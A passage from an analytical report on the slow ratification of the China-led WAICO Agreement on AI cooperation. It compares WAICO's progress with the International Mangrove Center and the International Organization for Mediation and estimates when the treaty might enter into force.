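China's stated aim in November was much the same as in July. On 17 July, the day after the signing, the Italian service of China's state radio, CRI, ran a headline about WAICO becoming fully operational as soon as possible (*Cina*, 2026). Three weeks later, SESEC described the organization as still settling its leadership and governance.

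In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was actively working to get WAICO into real operation, according to Guangming Daily. Guo used the same Chinese phrase on 9 November. He also described the ratification as part of preparing and setting up the organization, a more modest description than Xi's statement in July that WAICO had "come into being".

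The planning agency's involvement makes sense because it coordinates China's domestic "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. SESEC lists advancing "AI+" initiatives among the tasks of WAICO's platform for matching countries with suppliers. So WAICO is not purely a diplomatic project for the Chinese government, and the planning agency may be more involved in its practical work than the foreign ministry is.

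The Guangming Daily commentary also mentions a progress report that China published in October, between the signing and the ratification, but does not identify its subject. The report might have covered WAICO, or equally China's 2025 action plan on AI governance or the aid that Xi promised in July. It is therefore weak evidence of progress on WAICO.

### Whether the Agreement is in force

The Agreement was almost certainly not in force in early December 2026. It needed two more ratifications after China's, and in mid-November Chinese sources still wrote as though nobody else had ratified. Guo spoke of setting up the organization, and Guangming Daily wrote that China had set an example for the other founding members. Both remarks would make little sense if two other members had already ratified.

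That leaves about three weeks in which two governments could have deposited instruments unnoticed, since single deposits often get no news coverage. But the entry into force of a treaty that Xi has personally promoted would be a success for China, and its foreign ministry would very likely announce it.

Several things follow from the Agreement not being in force:

- There is no Council, and therefore no elected chairperson, no rules of procedure and no observers.
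- There is no budget based on members' contributions. Anything that WAICO spends before then must come from China or from other voluntary sources.
- Nobody is publicly known as the head of the Secretariat. China could appoint somebody to run things for the time being, but that person would have no mandate from the members.

An organization can still do a fair amount of work in this condition. The International Mangrove Center (IMC), an intergovernmental body in Shenzhen, China, that works to conserve mangrove forests, had an Interim Secretariat before its treaty took effect. According to the IMC's *Welcome Member States* (2026), a paper for the first meeting of its Council, the Interim Secretariat received the instruments of ratification and notified the signatories when the treaty entered into force. WAICO could use a similar office to find premises, draft rules for its Council and run training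 courses with Chinese money. But the courses would be Chinese aid under WAICO's name, and the other signatories would have no formal say in them.

### Where two more ratifications could come from

How quickly a signatory can ratify depends partly on whose approval it needs. The table gives the usual procedure in seven of the countries that signed on 16 July.

| Signatory | Who normally approves a treaty of this kind |
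|---|---|
| Brazil | Both houses of Congress, after which the president ratifies |
| Russia | Both houses of parliament, by a federal law that the president signs |
| Kazakhstan | Parliament, by a law that the president signs |
| South Africa | Both houses of parliament, unless the treaty is technical, administrative or executive |
| Pakistan | The federal cabinet |
| Malaysia | The cabinet, with parliament involved only if domestic law has to change |
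| Cuba | The Council of State, a small body that acts for the legislature between sessions |

Brazil looks like one of the slower cases. Its Congress often takes years over treaties, and the country held general elections in October 2026, so a new Congress is due to sit from February 2027. A WAICO treaty that requires annual contributions would compete for time with the new legislature's other business. Russia and Kazakhstan must also pass a law, but their parliaments rarely resist a treaty that the president wants, so their governments mostly control the timing.

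Pakistan, Malaysia and Cuba could move faster on paper because none of them needs a vote of the full legislature. Pakistan also sent its deputy prime minister to the ceremony. The process could still be slow, however, since a cabinet can leave a treaty off its agenda for as long as it likes.

International media had reported no ratification bill or cabinet decision in any of these countries by early December. This is weak evidence that there were none, since parliaments handle dozens of minor treaties that foreign reporters never cover. Guo's statement is better evidence, because if China was the first to ratify, no other signatory had completed ratification by 9 November.

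Signatories to a treaty on AI do not always ratify it quickly. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened, but the Dutch government's treaty database lists no Georgian ratification. The European Union signed on the same day and took 20 months to ratify. WAICO's slow start is fairly normal for a treaty on AI, and four and a half months is too short a time to conclude that its signatories have lost interest.

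### An unchanged count of 38

Press reports in mid-August put the number of founding members at 38, and Guo gave the same number in November. The organization may well have gained no members in between, but the unchanged count alone does not prove this.

The number refers to founding members, and it is unclear how long a country could become one. If signing in the autumn still made a country a founding member, as it had in July, each new signature would have raised the count above 38. An unchanged 38 would then mean that no new countries had signed, or that the ministry had not updated its number.

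If the list of founders closed in August, the number of founders could not have risen afterward, even if more countries signed. A country that signed in October would be an ordinary signatory, and a ministry that counts only founders would leave it out.

Even so, it is unlikely that many countries joined unnoticed. Accession needs the Council's approval, so no country could join that way in 2026. The only other way was to sign without the founder's title, and China had publicized the signatures in July, down to the names of individual ambassadors. It had little reason to publicize signatures less in the autumn, when new names would have shown that WAICO was still growing.

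Guo said that China welcomed more countries and looked forward to their joining, but he did not say whether they could still sign or would have to wait for the Council. If they could still sign, a government considering joining in November could do so that week and ratify later. Otherwise, it could only send a letter to the organization, where nobody yet had the authority to answer it.

### The International Mangrove Center

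The IMC is a useful comparison because it published the date on which each member deposited its instrument. Governments began signing its founding agreement at a ceremony in November 2024, and 21 states had signed by July 2026. Eight of them had completed the process:

| Member | Date of deposit | Months after the ceremony (approximate) | Signed the WAICO Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 12 February 2025 | 3 | Yes |
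| Laos | 17 June 2025 | 7 | Yes |
| Madagascar | 13 August 2025 | 9 | No |
| Pakistan | 27 August 2025 | 9 | Yes |
| Guinea | 7 October 2025 | 11 | No |
| Comoros | 18 December 2025 | 13 | No |
| Nicaragua | 21 January 2026 | 14 | Yes |
| China | 5 June 2026 | 19 | Yes |

The "No" entries are based on the 37 known names, so one of them could be wrong if the unidentified 38th founding member is Madagascar, Guinea or Comoros.

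The IMC agreement, the last entry, needed five instruments to enter into force, including one from the host country, China. Four other states had deposited theirs by 27 August 2025, leaving only China's. China deposited its instrument more than nine months later, and the agreement entered into force the same day.

WAICO avoids this problem. China has already approved ratification, and Magliveras mentions no requirement that the host be among the three ratifying states. If any three ratifications had been enough, the IMC agreement would have entered into force with Madagascar's deposit on 13 August 2025, nearly ten months earlier than it did.

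No signatory deposited an instrument between 5 June, when the agreement entered into force, and 26 July, when the Council met in Shenzhen with eight members. The other 13 signatories were still going through their domestic procedures, according to the IMC. This period provides no evidence that signatories rush to ratify once an organization starts work, but seven weeks is too short to rule out that entry into force influences hesitant governments.

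### The International Organization for Mediation

The mediation body started operating much faster. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba, which all later signed the WAICO Agreement too. The convention, like the WAICO Agreement, needed three ratifications to enter into force, and it did so at the end of August 2025. The organization opened on 20 October with Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong, as secretary-general.

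The opening came 143 days after the signing. On 5 December 2026, the WAICO Agreement was 142 days old and had one known ratification, and the organization had no named head.

| | Mangrove Center | Mediation organization | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatures | November 2024 | 30 May 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Ratifications needed | 5, including China's | 3 | 3 |
| China's step | Deposit on 5 June 2026 | Legislature's approval on 27 June 2025 | Legislature's approval on 6 November 2026 |
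| Entry into force | 5 June 2026 | End of August 2025 | Not by early December 2026, as far as is known |
| Start of work | First Council meeting on 26 July 2026 | Opening on 20 October 2025 | None yet |

Preparation probably explains much of the difference. The mediation body had a preparatory office in Hong Kong from February 2023, more than two years before the signing, and governments negotiated the convention during that time. WAICO went from a proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year, and as late as June 2026 Chinese state media still called its Shanghai headquarters tentative. China seems to be doing some of the work for WAICO after the signing that it did for the mediation body beforehand.

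The mediation body also shows that signatories close to China can ratify within three months when somebody has done the preparatory work and presses for it. They did not do so for WAICO. Magliveras presumed that the organizers were hoping for a quick, joint round of ratifications, but this had not happened by December.

### What the two cases suggest for WAICO

WAICO needs two ratifications besides China's for the Agreement to enter into force. The IMC had two from countries other than China after about seven months. At the same pace, counting from 16 July 2026, the Agreement could enter into force roughly in the middle of February 2027.

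Looking only at countries that signed both treaties gives a slightly later date. Cuba took three months to ratify the IMC agreement. At that pace it would have ratified the WAICO Agreement by mid-October 2026, but Guo's statement that China was first to ratify means that Cuba had not. Laos, which took seven months, and Pakistan, which took nine, would be next, bringing the Agreement into force around April 2027. If WAICO keeps to the IMC's interval, the first Council meeting might follow about seven weeks later, in May or June.

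The estimate for membership is less encouraging for China. Eight of the IMC's 21 signatories, or 38%, were members 20 months after the ceremony. The same share of WAICO's 38 founding members, all of which newspapers count as members, would be 14 or 15 countries in March 2028. With 14 members, the Council would need ten present to make a decision. If only ten attended and they could not reach consensus, seven governments could adopt a technical standard in WAICO's name.

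These are illustrations more than forecasts, because two organizations are a very small sample and one's treaty took about six times as long as the other's to enter into force. WAICO would already be operating if it had moved at the mediation body's pace. The IMC's average is also misleading in one respect, because China's own delay determined when that agreement took effect, and China has acted early this time.

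A more serious objection to the comparison is that joining the IMC does not harm a government's relations with Washington, since hardly anyone opposes mangrove conservation. Joining WAICO could, because the US State Department had hardened its line on rival AI initiatives by late October. A founding member that has only signed can still tell American officials that it is not bound by anything, but it could not say so after ratifying. Governments with a lot at stake in American chips or investment, such as Kazakhstan and Indonesia, therefore now have a reason not to ratify that no signatory of the IMC agreement had.

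This pressure matters much less for countries such as Cuba, Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, which have little American goodwill to lose. If they are among the first to ratify, the early Council will be much less varied than the list of signatories. Other governments might then find it harder to present WAICO at home as a neutral forum for development, and might wait even longer to ratify. A quick ratification by a country like Malaysia or South Africa would therefore help WAICO beyond adding one vote.

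China could speed up ratification by offering the first places on training courses to countries that have ratified, or by holding the first Council meeting alongside the next World AI Conference in Shanghai, which normally takes place in July. The meeting date would give ministries a deadline. The experience of the IMC and the mediation body doesn't show whether China will use such incentives, or how strongly other governments would respond.

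Contributions could have the opposite effect, because each member of a small organization must pay more unless China or outside donors make up the difference. Magliveras thinks some members may seriously consider withdrawing if the membership stays small. Countries that have signed but not ratified could simply do nothing. They would owe no contributions and would not have to give a year's notice, and China would presumably still count them as founding members.
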